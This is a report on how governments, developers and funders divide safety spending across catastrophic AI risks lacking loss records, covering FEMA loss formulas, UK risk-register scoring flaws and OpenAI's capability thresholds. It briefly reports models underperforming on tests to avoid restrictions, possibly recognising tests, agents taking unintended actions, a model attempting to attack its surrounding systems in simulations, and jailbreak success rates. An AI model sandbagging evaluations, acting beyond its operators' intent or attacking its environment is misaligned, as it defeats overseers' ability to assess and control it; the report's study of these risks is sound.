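# Allocating Safety Funding Across Catastrophic AI Risks Without Loss Records

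## What is being allocated, and why missing loss records matter

Governments, AI developers and philanthropic funders spend money and staff time on making catastrophes from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of widespread and significant harm, on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. AI could contribute to such harm in several different ways, and no budget is large enough to guard fully against all of them. Each funder therefore has to decide, for example, how much to spend on stopping AI-assisted biological attacks and how much on keeping AI systems under human control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, name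 prioritising among diverse risks as a key challenge for policymakers. The review makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say how to prioritise.

When planners allocate funding for hazards like floods and house fires, they rely largely on loss records, which show how often each hazard has caused harm and how much. AI catastrophes have no loss record, and this causes most of the difficulties in dividing funding among them.

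### The budgets and the hazards

Governments fund research, test new models, and pay for preparedness, including stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats. Developers pay for evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do), filters that block dangerous requests, and security against model theft. Philanthropic funders mostly make grants to researchers and independent organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) illustrates what research money alone can buy, including system evaluations, assessments of loss-of-control risk, secure facilities for running evaluations, and methods for specifying, building and verifying trustworthy systems.

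Developers have a reason to underfund safety research, because it has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the distortions that lead the industry to do too little of it. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the article.) Public and charitable money therefore often has to cover work that developers would rather someone else paid for.

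A hazard is a source of possible harm, and four of them dominate the discussion of AI catastrophe.

Biological and chemical misuse means using an AI system to help make or release a weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Experts still dispute how much such help enables a novice to do without equipment, regulated materials and practice.

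A cyberattack becomes catastrophic when it takes down something like a power grid or a financial system. AI systems can already find the software flaws that attackers need. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence was published before December 2025 and so excludes the incidents of 2026, which bear on how probable loss of control now looks. Chin distinguishes a sudden form, in which one very capable system takes over quickly, from a gradual one, in which people hand over so much work and so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

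Extreme concentration of power would mean a small group using AI to take or keep control that nobody else can check. Chin briefly mentions that AI-enabled surveillance could support authoritarian regimes. Bengio and colleagues report a related worry that a few people could tamper with a highly capable model during development and so gain covert influence over its behaviour.

These hazards overlap. An AI system that had escaped control would probably need hacking skills to stay at large, so a dollar spent on cyber defence may reduce two hazards at once.

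### Pricing a risk from a loss record

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes an index of natural-hazard risk for every American county, and its method shows the standard calculation in a simple form. FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* multiplies three numbers:

expected annual loss = exposure × annualized frequency × historic loss ratio

Exposure is the value of what a hazard could damage. For many hazards, annualized frequency is the number of recorded events divided by the number of years on record. FEMA's *Historic Loss Ratio* explains the last factor, which is the share of the exposed value that one event is expected to destroy.

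A hypothetical county has $2 billion of buildings on a flood plain. It recorded five floods in 50 years, or 0.1 a year, and the average flood destroyed 0.5% of the exposed value, or $10 million. The expected annual loss is $2 billion × 0.1 × 0.005, or $1 million. An insurer covering all the buildings would need about $1 million a year in premiums to pay claims, before costs or profit.

FEMA also counts deaths and injuries, treating each death, or every ten injuries, as $11.6 million of economic loss. If each flood in the invented county killed one person on average, deaths would add 0.1 × $11.6 million, or $1.16 million a year, and the total would more than double. The frequency of floods comes from the record, but somebody chose the dollar value of a life, so even where data are plentiful, a risk estimate contains a judgement about what matters.

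The general quantity is expected loss, which is the probability of each outcome times its loss, summed over all outcomes. With *p* for the probabilities and *L* for the losses, it is *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …, including the very bad and very improbable outcomes. FEMA's version replaces the separate flood outcomes with one average flood, which works because there have been enough floods to average.

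### Why the calculation breaks down for AI

Because no AI catastrophe has been recorded, FEMA's formula gives such an event a frequency of zero, and so an expected loss of zero, however large the other factors are. Nobody thinks this is the right answer. FEMA has the same problem on a small scale in neighbourhoods with no recorded tornado or landslide, and its *Annualized Frequency* describes several fixes. The question is whether any of them would work for AI catastrophes.

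One way to make up for missing loss records is to use records from nearby places. FEMA divides the country into 49-kilometre squares and assigns each community the number of tornadoes in its square. For AI catastrophes, the closest equivalent is attacks that happened without modern AI. Chin offers two examples. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others, and Stuxnet, a computer worm, reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. These cases show that such attacks are possible, but five deaths are far fewer than the several million at issue, and neither case involved modern AI, whose effect the budget holder wants to know.

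Another way to fill gaps in the record is for experts to assign a minimum frequency to places that have no recorded event but face some risk because of their location. This minimum is typically about one event in the period of record. With a century of weather data, that gives 1% a year, which is a tolerable placeholder. The record for today's general-purpose AI is only about four years long, counted from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the same convention would give one catastrophe every four years. That figure comes entirely from the shortness of the record. It would fall with each year that passed without a catastrophe, even if the systems were becoming more dangerous.

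A 50-year flood record is useful because the river of 50 years ago was roughly the same river, but AI systems are changing fast. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as improving significantly from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes far longer to collect. They call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which measures taken early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves society exposed. Research on biological misuse has already faced this problem. Early uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet, found little or no effect. A later one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Small and unrepresentative samples account for some of the difference, but the older studies had also gone out of date. Waiting for a longer record does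 not fix this, because by the time the data are in, they describe models that few people still use.

Attackers also adapt. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that detects phishing, or fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures when they design attempt 101. A naive model that treats each attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution, like a roll of a die, misses this, so 100 blocked attacks make the defence look safer than it is. Insurers have faced this problem with cybercrime for years, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, concedes that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse of AI.

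Loss of control poses a similar problem, though no criminal is involved. In some experiments, AI models have scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Unlike a river, whose level does not depend on whether anyone measures it, a model may behave differently when tested. If it does, a long series of good test results is weaker evidence than it looks.

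*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses a classic list of conditions for insurability, including that losses are random, that they are independent of one another, and that the largest possible loss has a bound. Independence matters most. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. It can expect about 100 fires a year, and in nearly every year the count will fall between 70 and 130. Now suppose the houses can only burn all together, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of that happening each year. The expected loss is still 100 houses a year, but no single year's loss is ever near that figure. In almost every year the insurer pays nothing, and then one year it owes a thousand times its annual premium income and goes bankrupt.

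AI catastrophes look much more like the second case. A few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the limit of private insurance at losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, and describes much larger losses, such as those from the collapse of critical infrastructure, as all but privately uninsurable.

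Pricing is still possible in principle. Trout argues that a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, could take on catastrophic AI risks and make its policyholders more careful, though he expects it would take a government mandate to create one. The insurer would have to base its prices on models and expert judgement because it would have no claims data.

### Judgement in place of data

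The usual test of expert judgement is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Someone who gives a 10% probability to each of 100 different events is well calibrated if about ten of them happen. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts in calibration before asking them about AI. But nobody can test calibration on the forecasts that matter most. A panel that puts the yearly chance of an AI-caused pandemic at 1 in 1,000 would have to wait many centuries to find out whether it was right. Its members can only show that they are well calibrated on other questions, and the budget holder has to hope that the skill carries over.

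RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. AI hazards include examples of all three. Arguments for a sudden loss of control, as Chin observes, typically do not spell out the physical steps that would lead to catastrophe, so the dispute is over how the system works. The steps to biological misuse are fairly well known, but people disagree about the probabilities, especially about how much the practical barriers still hold back a novice. Concentration of power raises the question of valuation, because there is no agreed way to weigh lost political freedom against lost lives.

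### Estimating, ranking and allocating

Prioritising AI risks involves at least three jobs, though people talk about it as a single one. Doing one of them well does not mean the others are done.

Estimating a risk means saying how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, in units such as deaths or dollars a year. Much of what is called AI risk estimation does not go this far. Touzet and colleagues point out that a score on a test of dangerous capabilities is only an input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would misuse the model, against what target, and through which steps.

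Ranking puts hazards in order. Rankings are usually kept in a risk register, such as the UK's National Risk Register, which is a maintained list of hazards with an assessment of each one's likelihood and impact and usually an owner responsible for it. A ranking needs less information than an estimate. If one hazard costs between $10 billion and $100 billion a year and another between $10 million and $1 billion, the order is clear even though both estimates are very imprecise. But a ranking omits the size of the losses. FEMA calculates losses in dollars and then scores each community by its national rank, so if every county halved its expected losses, the scores would not change.

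To allocate money across risks, a budget holder needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce each risk, which neither an estimate nor a ranking of the risks shows. Suppose hazard A is accurately estimated to have an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and hazard B $2 billion. If $50 million would cut A's expected loss by 0.1% or B's by 5%, it would avert $10 million a year if spent on A or $100 million a year if spent on B. The money should go to B, even though A's expected loss is five times as large.

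It is easy to confuse ranking risks with deciding where money would reduce them. Touzet and colleagues illustrate a method that engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Their example is an AI system that learns to deceive its trainers, which scores as catastrophic, improbable and almost undetectable. They write that this extreme score "justifies significant investment in further risk quantification and mitigation". It is a reasonable basis for funding quantification, since a poorly understood catastrophe is worth analysts' time. But the score does not measure how much mitigation spending would reduce the risk, and money may do little to prevent a failure that is almost impossible to detect.

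## How governments score and rank hazards in risk registers

The United Kingdom is a useful example because it publishes much of its method for ranking hazards. Its government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the most serious risks to the country and releases a public version, the National Risk Register. It published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. According to the government's short companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. They range from heatwaves to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

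The fullest public description of the scoring is the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), a web page that accompanied the 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register*. The *National Risk Register* (2025) repeated that description almost word for word and gave the numerical scales. The 2026 guide confirms the outline but gives much less detail, so the finer points of the method date from 2023, and the government may have revised some of them since.

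### Scoring a cyberattack on a water company

The hazards the government added in 2026 include a cyberattack on water infrastructure. AI already affects this hazard because it can help attackers find and exploit software flaws.

A hazard first has to qualify for the assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published the entry test from an earlier edition, which required a hazard to be a civil emergency or a serious threat to national security, and to be credible within two years. In general, that meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 probability in the next year, or credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry out an attack and that the country was vulnerable to it. The second route can admit a hazard that has never happened, because it doesn't require a record of past events. An attack on a water company qualifies easily this way. Loss of control of an AI system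 has no attacker in the usual sense, so it would probably have to qualify on probability. Although the 1-in-100,000 threshold is low, someone would still have to produce evidence that the probability reaches it.

Each hazard then goes to a lead government department, usually the one with day-to-day responsibility for the sector. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published with the 2026 register, confirms that this department assesses likelihood and impact. The same department leads the planning for the hazard. It knows the sector best, but it has a stake in the score because a high one may help it ask for money, while a low one may spare it questions about its preparations.

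The department scores a reasonable worst-case scenario for cyberattacks on water, rather than such attacks in general. This scenario is the worst plausible form of the hazard, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the scenario, in which an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive malware, and the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. A large population loses water and sewage services, some people die, and recovery takes several months.

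The next step is to estimate likelihood, the chance that this scenario happens at least once within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious hazards. For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious hazards, under the 2023 method, analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into one percentage. The percentage then becomes a score from 1 to 5.

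Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. Under the 2023 method, the department scores each from 0 to 5 and combines the results into a single impact score. The scales for likelihood, deaths and economic cost in the 2025 register look like this:

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
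|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The water attack scores 4 for likelihood (5–25%) and 3 for impact ("moderate"). According to Infosecurity Magazine, "moderate" means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

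The 2026 guide describes the impact score slightly differently, as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions. If this means the worst dimension sets the score, a hazard that is severe on one dimension would score the same as one that is equally severe on all seven. The older wording, in which the dimension scores are "combined", suggests that the second hazard would score higher. The difference could matter for AI hazards like extreme concentration of power, which might do most of its harm on one or two dimensions. Loss of political freedom has no obvious place among the seven, though parts of it might count under security or public behaviour.

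Outside technical and scientific experts then review the department's work. In 2026 they sat in panels, each with an independent chair. In 2023 the Cabinet Office described their job as adding to the information, pointing out uncertainty and resolving inconsistencies in how departments had scored impact. They start from the department's assessment and challenge it, so their review is a weaker check than a second estimate made without seeing the first. It still makes it harder for one department to score more generously than another.

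The 2023 method also gives each score a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the score. The register shows this uncertainty as lines extending from a dot on a small chart for each hazard. For one new hazard, a digital outage like the failed CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, the 2026 register puts likelihood anywhere from 1% to more than 25% and impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. The low end is a 1% chance of losing £100 million, or £1 million of expected loss. The high end is at least a 25% chance of losing £10 billion, or £2.5 billion of expected loss, which is 2,500 times as much.

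Finally, the government places the hazard on the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. The main matrix shows each hazard as a number in a cell, without the uncertainty lines, so the position of a digital outage looks as certain as that of a flood.

The Cabinet Office explained in 2023 that the government groups some sensitive hazards by theme and plots only the average of their scores on the public matrix. Cyberattacks on infrastructure were one such group in the 2025 edition. Infosecurity Magazine reports identical scores in 2026 for attacks on water companies, data centres and police systems, which may be the average for a group. Averaging these scores can also mislead. Suppose one attack has a likelihood of 0.5%, which scores 2, and another has a likelihood of 20%, which scores 4. The average score is 3, which corresponds to a likelihood of 1–5%, but the average likelihood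 is about 10%, which scores 4.

### Where AI appears

The UK government classifies AI as a chronic risk, its term for a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are also chronic risks. The government removed chronic risks from its main risk assessment in 2022 and now analyses them separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26, including the "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence".

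Chronic risks have a separate method because they are systemic and long-lasting, which makes the usual probability-based assessment less effective. Instead, analysts review the literature, hold workshops on possible futures, and map how chronic and acute risks could affect one another. The guidance for users gives an example in which AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe, while a shortage of skilled workers leaves companies unable to hire enough defenders. Exercises like this help an organisation find its weak points, but they do not produce a likelihood score, so nobody can use them to rank AI against hazards such as floods.

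The chronic category suits some AI hazards. Chin's gradual form of loss of control is close to the government's definition of a chronic risk. An AI-assisted biological attack would be an acute risk under the government's definition, because it would be a discrete event that demanded an emergency response. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2023 that the implications of AI span both categories.

AI also enters the register indirectly, through its effect on acute hazards. At each update of the register, departments must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with their own hazards and make them worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, making them faster, more efficient and open to less skilled attackers. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, published when the government announced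 seven new risks in the 2026 edition, linked several of the cyber risks to the rapid spread of AI.

The published score for the water attack should therefore already include the effect of AI, but a reader cannot tell how large that effect is. If AI had doubled the likelihood from 6% to 12%, the hazard would have stayed in the 5–25% band. A funder deciding what to spend on AI safeguards needs to know about that increase of six percentage points, which the score would not show.

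The UK government has an AI risk register separate from the National Risk Register. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answering as a Cabinet Office minister, did not say that it would. He pointed to the chronic-risk work and to the AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which he said covers the full spectrum of AI risks to the UK, including loss-of-control scenarios. Five months later, the government's guide to the 2026 edition of the National Risk Register described AI as a chronic risk and an influence on other hazards, and mentioned no loss-of-control scenario among the additions.

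The department's AI register does not appear to be public, and Jarvis did not say whether the government would publish it. Outsiders therefore do not know what scale it uses, how likely officials think loss of control is, or whether anyone has compared that risk with a pandemic or a power cut. It is also uncertain who owns the register, because the publication details of *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) show that by October 2026 the AI minister was speaking for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The reorganisation is a good time to ask who is responsible for keeping the register current.

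Events since July have made the omission harder to defend. In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several incidents over the summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. In each, an AI agent left to work on a task for hours or days took consequential actions that its operators had not intended. These incidents were not catastrophes, but they are evidence about likelihood that departments did not have when they prepared the 2026 edition. The government has said since 2025 that it can update its assessment as often as it needs to, so it could consider them before the next edition.

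A department scoring such an incident would first have to decide whether it was malicious, and that choice would affect the score before anyone considered the evidence. The operators meant no harm, which suggests treating the incident as an accident, with its likelihood over five years estimated from data. But an agent that looks for weaknesses in a computer system behaves much like an attacker, which suggests treating the incident as an attack, with its likelihood over two years judged from intent, capability and vulnerability.

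In October 2026 Narayan announced changes to a planned cybersecurity law to protect organisations from loss-of-control risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The changes include the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. A few years of such reports would let departments count these events, which may give them better evidence, though the near misses would come from models that developers had since replaced.

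### How scoring distorts a ranking

Risk matrices are popular because they let people compare unlike hazards on one page. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised them in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and simple arithmetic shows how they can go wrong.

Suppose a risk matrix has one impact band for losses from 10 to 100, in any unit, and its likelihood score rises from 2 to 3 at 1%. Hazard A has a likelihood of 0.9% and a loss of 99, and hazard B has a likelihood of 1.1% and a loss of 11. Both get the same impact score, but A scores 2 for likelihood and B scores 3, so the matrix ranks B higher. A's expected loss is 0.009 × 99, or about 0.89, which is more than seven times B's expected loss of 0.011 × 11, or about 0.12.

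Within a closed band, this error cannot exceed the width of the impact band, a factor of about five for deaths in the UK register and ten for money. The top band has no upper edge, so the error there has no limit. Every disaster that kills more than 1,000 people scores 5 for deaths, whether it kills 1,100 or three million. A hazard with a 1.1% chance of killing 1,100 people would rank above one with a 0.9% chance of killing three million, although their expected deaths are about 12 and 27,000. The AI catastrophes that concern funders most, with deaths in the millions, all fall in this open band, so they receive the same catastrophic rating as disasters thousands of times smaller.

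The bottom likelihood band has a similar problem. A hazard with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year, the minimum in the old entry test, has about a 0.005% chance over five years. It scores 1, as does any hazard with a chance of up to 0.2%, a limit 40 times higher. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe could easily differ by that much and still get the same score.

Assessing malicious hazards over two years, but floods and accidents over five, causes a different error. A malicious hazard with a 4% chance of happening in two years scores 3. If the danger stays constant, its chance of happening in five years is 1 − 0.96^2.5, or about 10%, which scores 4. Any malicious hazard between about 2% and 5% over two years would also move up a band if departments scored it over five. The method therefore makes attacks, including AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons or malware, look less likely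 relative to accidents than they are.

The UK government uses the shorter period because malicious threats change much more quickly, which is a sensible reason. For AI, even two years is a long time. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of that trend. At that rate, it would grow almost 28-fold in two years. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A department that estimates likelihood from last year's attacks will probably underestimate it. Shortening the period further would make the scores even harder to compare with those for floods. It would be better to convert every hazard's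 likelihood to an annual rate before scoring it.

Scoring a hazard by its reasonable worst-case scenario can leave out most of its expected loss. A hazard with a 5% chance of killing 100 people and a 0.01% chance of killing a million has 105 expected deaths, 100 of them from the second outcome. The scenario would probably describe the first outcome and exclude the second as too unlikely, along with 95% of the expected deaths. Excluding extremes matters little for burst pipes or train crashes, because the extremes add little expected loss, but they are the main reason people worry about AI.

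The scales also imply that the monetary value of a life depends on the severity of the event. One death and £1 million of damage both score 1. About 1,000 deaths and £10 billion of damage are both on the edge of a score of 5, which values each death at £10 million. The implied value rises tenfold across the table because the bands for money widen faster than the bands for deaths. FEMA's index instead uses the same value per death for disasters of every size, and readers who disagree with that value can substitute another and recalculate.

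Some readers add another error by multiplying the two scores, a common practice with risk matrices. Each step on the UK's likelihood scale represents a fivefold increase, as does each step on its scale for deaths, so the sum of the scores is a rough guide to expected deaths, but the product is not. For example, a 0.1% chance of 2,500 deaths and a 2.5% chance of 100 deaths both give 2.5 expected deaths. The first hazard scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, and the second scores 3 for both. Both sums are 6, but the products are 5 and 9. Multiplying the scores therefore moves rare catastrophes, including AI hazards, down the list.

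Even perfect scores would depend on whose losses they counted. The UK assessment focuses on domestic harm, including when the event happens abroad. A national government can defend that choice, but a philanthropic funder who cares equally about deaths in every country cannot adopt the resulting ranking.

A hazard's rank also depends on whether the assessor counts existing protection. The national register treats a pandemic as one of the country's most significant risks. NHS England's *Risk management*, which describes the health service's own risk registers, ranks a cyber incident above a pandemic. It explains that NHS England has already prepared for a pandemic, while a cyber incident would severely affect the organisation. Both rankings may be right for their purposes. But a budget holder who uses NHS England's ranking to guide spending might cut the preparation that lowered the pandemic's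 rating, and the risk would then rise again.

FEMA's index publishes the dollar figures behind its ranks, so users can see how much worse one American county's risk is than another's. The UK register publishes bands, and users cannot recover the original estimates from them. But the UK method can score a cyberattack that has never happened, because it accepts a judgement about intent, capability and vulnerability where FEMA's method requires a frequency.

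### Registers as planning tools

Defenders of the UK register can reply that these criticisms judge it by the wrong standard. The Cabinet Office calls it "a planning tool" to help professionals prepare, and says it is not intended as a prediction. The government picks a range of hazards rather than trying to list every risk. Together, these hazards would cause most of the problems an emergency can bring, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and the loss of essential services, and the government prepares for those common consequences whatever their cause.

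Crude scores may be good enough for this purpose. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm, a software fault or an AI-assisted attack cuts off its power. Even if the register's estimate of the attack's likelihood is wrong by a factor of five, the other hazards still justify the generator. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, drawing on the Academy's review of the national assessment method, recommends building scenarios for a similar reason. Scenarios let planners explore uncertainty and look for measures they are unlikely to regret however events turn out. A worst-case scenario can be useful in this way even if nobody agrees on its probability.

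The approach also suits hazards that occur together. According to Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, the government encourages officials to look for linked and compound risks each time they update the assessment, and the 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios. An AI-enabled attack could disable power and communications at once, and a water company that has planned for both failures happening together will cope better than one that has planned for each separately.

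This reply is strongest for spending on response and recovery. Stockpiles, emergency teams and backup systems protect people from many hazards, including some that nobody listed. But a plan can fit the listed scenario too closely, as the UK found when it had planned for an influenza pandemic and faced Covid-19 instead. Some AI emergencies would also need skills that no flood or storm requires. For example, generic emergency planning would not have supplied ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents. In October 2026 the government asked its AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and others to develop such methods.

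Prevention depends much more on the cause. Money spent on stopping the theft of an AI model, or on testing whether the model helps people make a pathogen, does nothing for flood victims. It pays off only if the particular hazard is likely and severe enough and the money reduces it. Governments therefore can't justify this spending by the consequences the hazard shares with other hazards. They have to rely on estimates for that hazard, which are the weakest part of the register.

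The government describes the register as more than a planning tool. The 2026 guide tells businesses and emergency planners that consistent scoring lets them compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions. The resilience plan aims to assess how prepared the country is so that it can target resources. Both use the scores to guide where effort should go, so errors of sevenfold or more cost money.

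## How AI developers choose which hazards get safeguards

The UK government estimates how likely a hazard is before deciding where to place it. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly leave that estimate out. They list the abilities that would make a model dangerous, test each new model for them, and strengthen the safeguards on any model that has one of them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will strengthen safeguards.

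Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 such policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that most set thresholds and that eight include conditions for halting development.

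Thresholds suit hazards without loss records because a developer can test what a model does today. But they rank hazards very coarsely, only by whether a hazard has a threshold and whether a model has crossed it.

### From hazard to release decision at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) shows each step of the method. OpenAI (May 2026) said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

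OpenAI begins by selecting categories. It looks only at severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then tracks an ability if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
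- **Severe:** at least one plausible version of the threat would cause severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

None of these criteria requires a probability. A hazard with a 1-in-10 chance and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance can both pass.

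Three categories met all of OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI measures these tracked categories at each major release and prepares safeguards for them. It thinks five other abilities could contribute to severe harm, but they don't meet all the criteria, so it calls them research categories: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. For these, OpenAI works on threat models and better tests, and it may move a category to the tracked list later. A research category can still affect safeguards, but it has no High or Critical threshold of its own.

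The developer then defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each tracked category. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one creates a new kind of route.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
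| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

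The amount of risk each label represents varies by row. OpenAI associates the Critical biological threshold with millions of deaths, but gives no comparable figure for cyberattacks. Even within one row, a threshold measures capability, which is only one input to expected loss.

OpenAI then tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Automated tests come first, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign. Experts may follow with slower work, such as trying to break the model or running laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound because users may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including the test scores, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained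 on X that version 2 no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that someone has trained further for a particular use, but Fortune (2025) reported that he was happy overall to see the update.

OpenAI considers two ways a model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could exploit it, or the model could act harmfully on its own. OpenAI addresses the first risk with refusals, monitoring and vetted access, and the second with alignment training, oversight and restricted permissions. Models with High capability require safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability also require them during development. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

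Finally, OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. The framework sets no maximum probability of harm, so two people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Under one clause of its policy, OpenAI considers how much a safeguard would achieve. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI's own safeguards will prevent less harm, because attackers can use the other model. OpenAI may then relax its requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its protections remain stronger than the rival's. This is close to the marginal reasoning needed to set a budget, but OpenAI uses it only to decide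 whether to relax safeguards, not to choose among hazards.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical threshold

OpenAI applied the Critical label for the first time in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's new model, Astra, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

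This is strong evidence about capability, but the evidence about safeguards is harder to interpret. In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences that can stop an attacker when the model fails to refuse. Nobody can convert the 91.5% into a probability of a catastrophic attack without knowing who is attacking and how well those defences work.

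OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around them when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of simulated tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, although a capable model may recognise a test. Anthropic cites this possibility as a reason it cannot guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case for safety.

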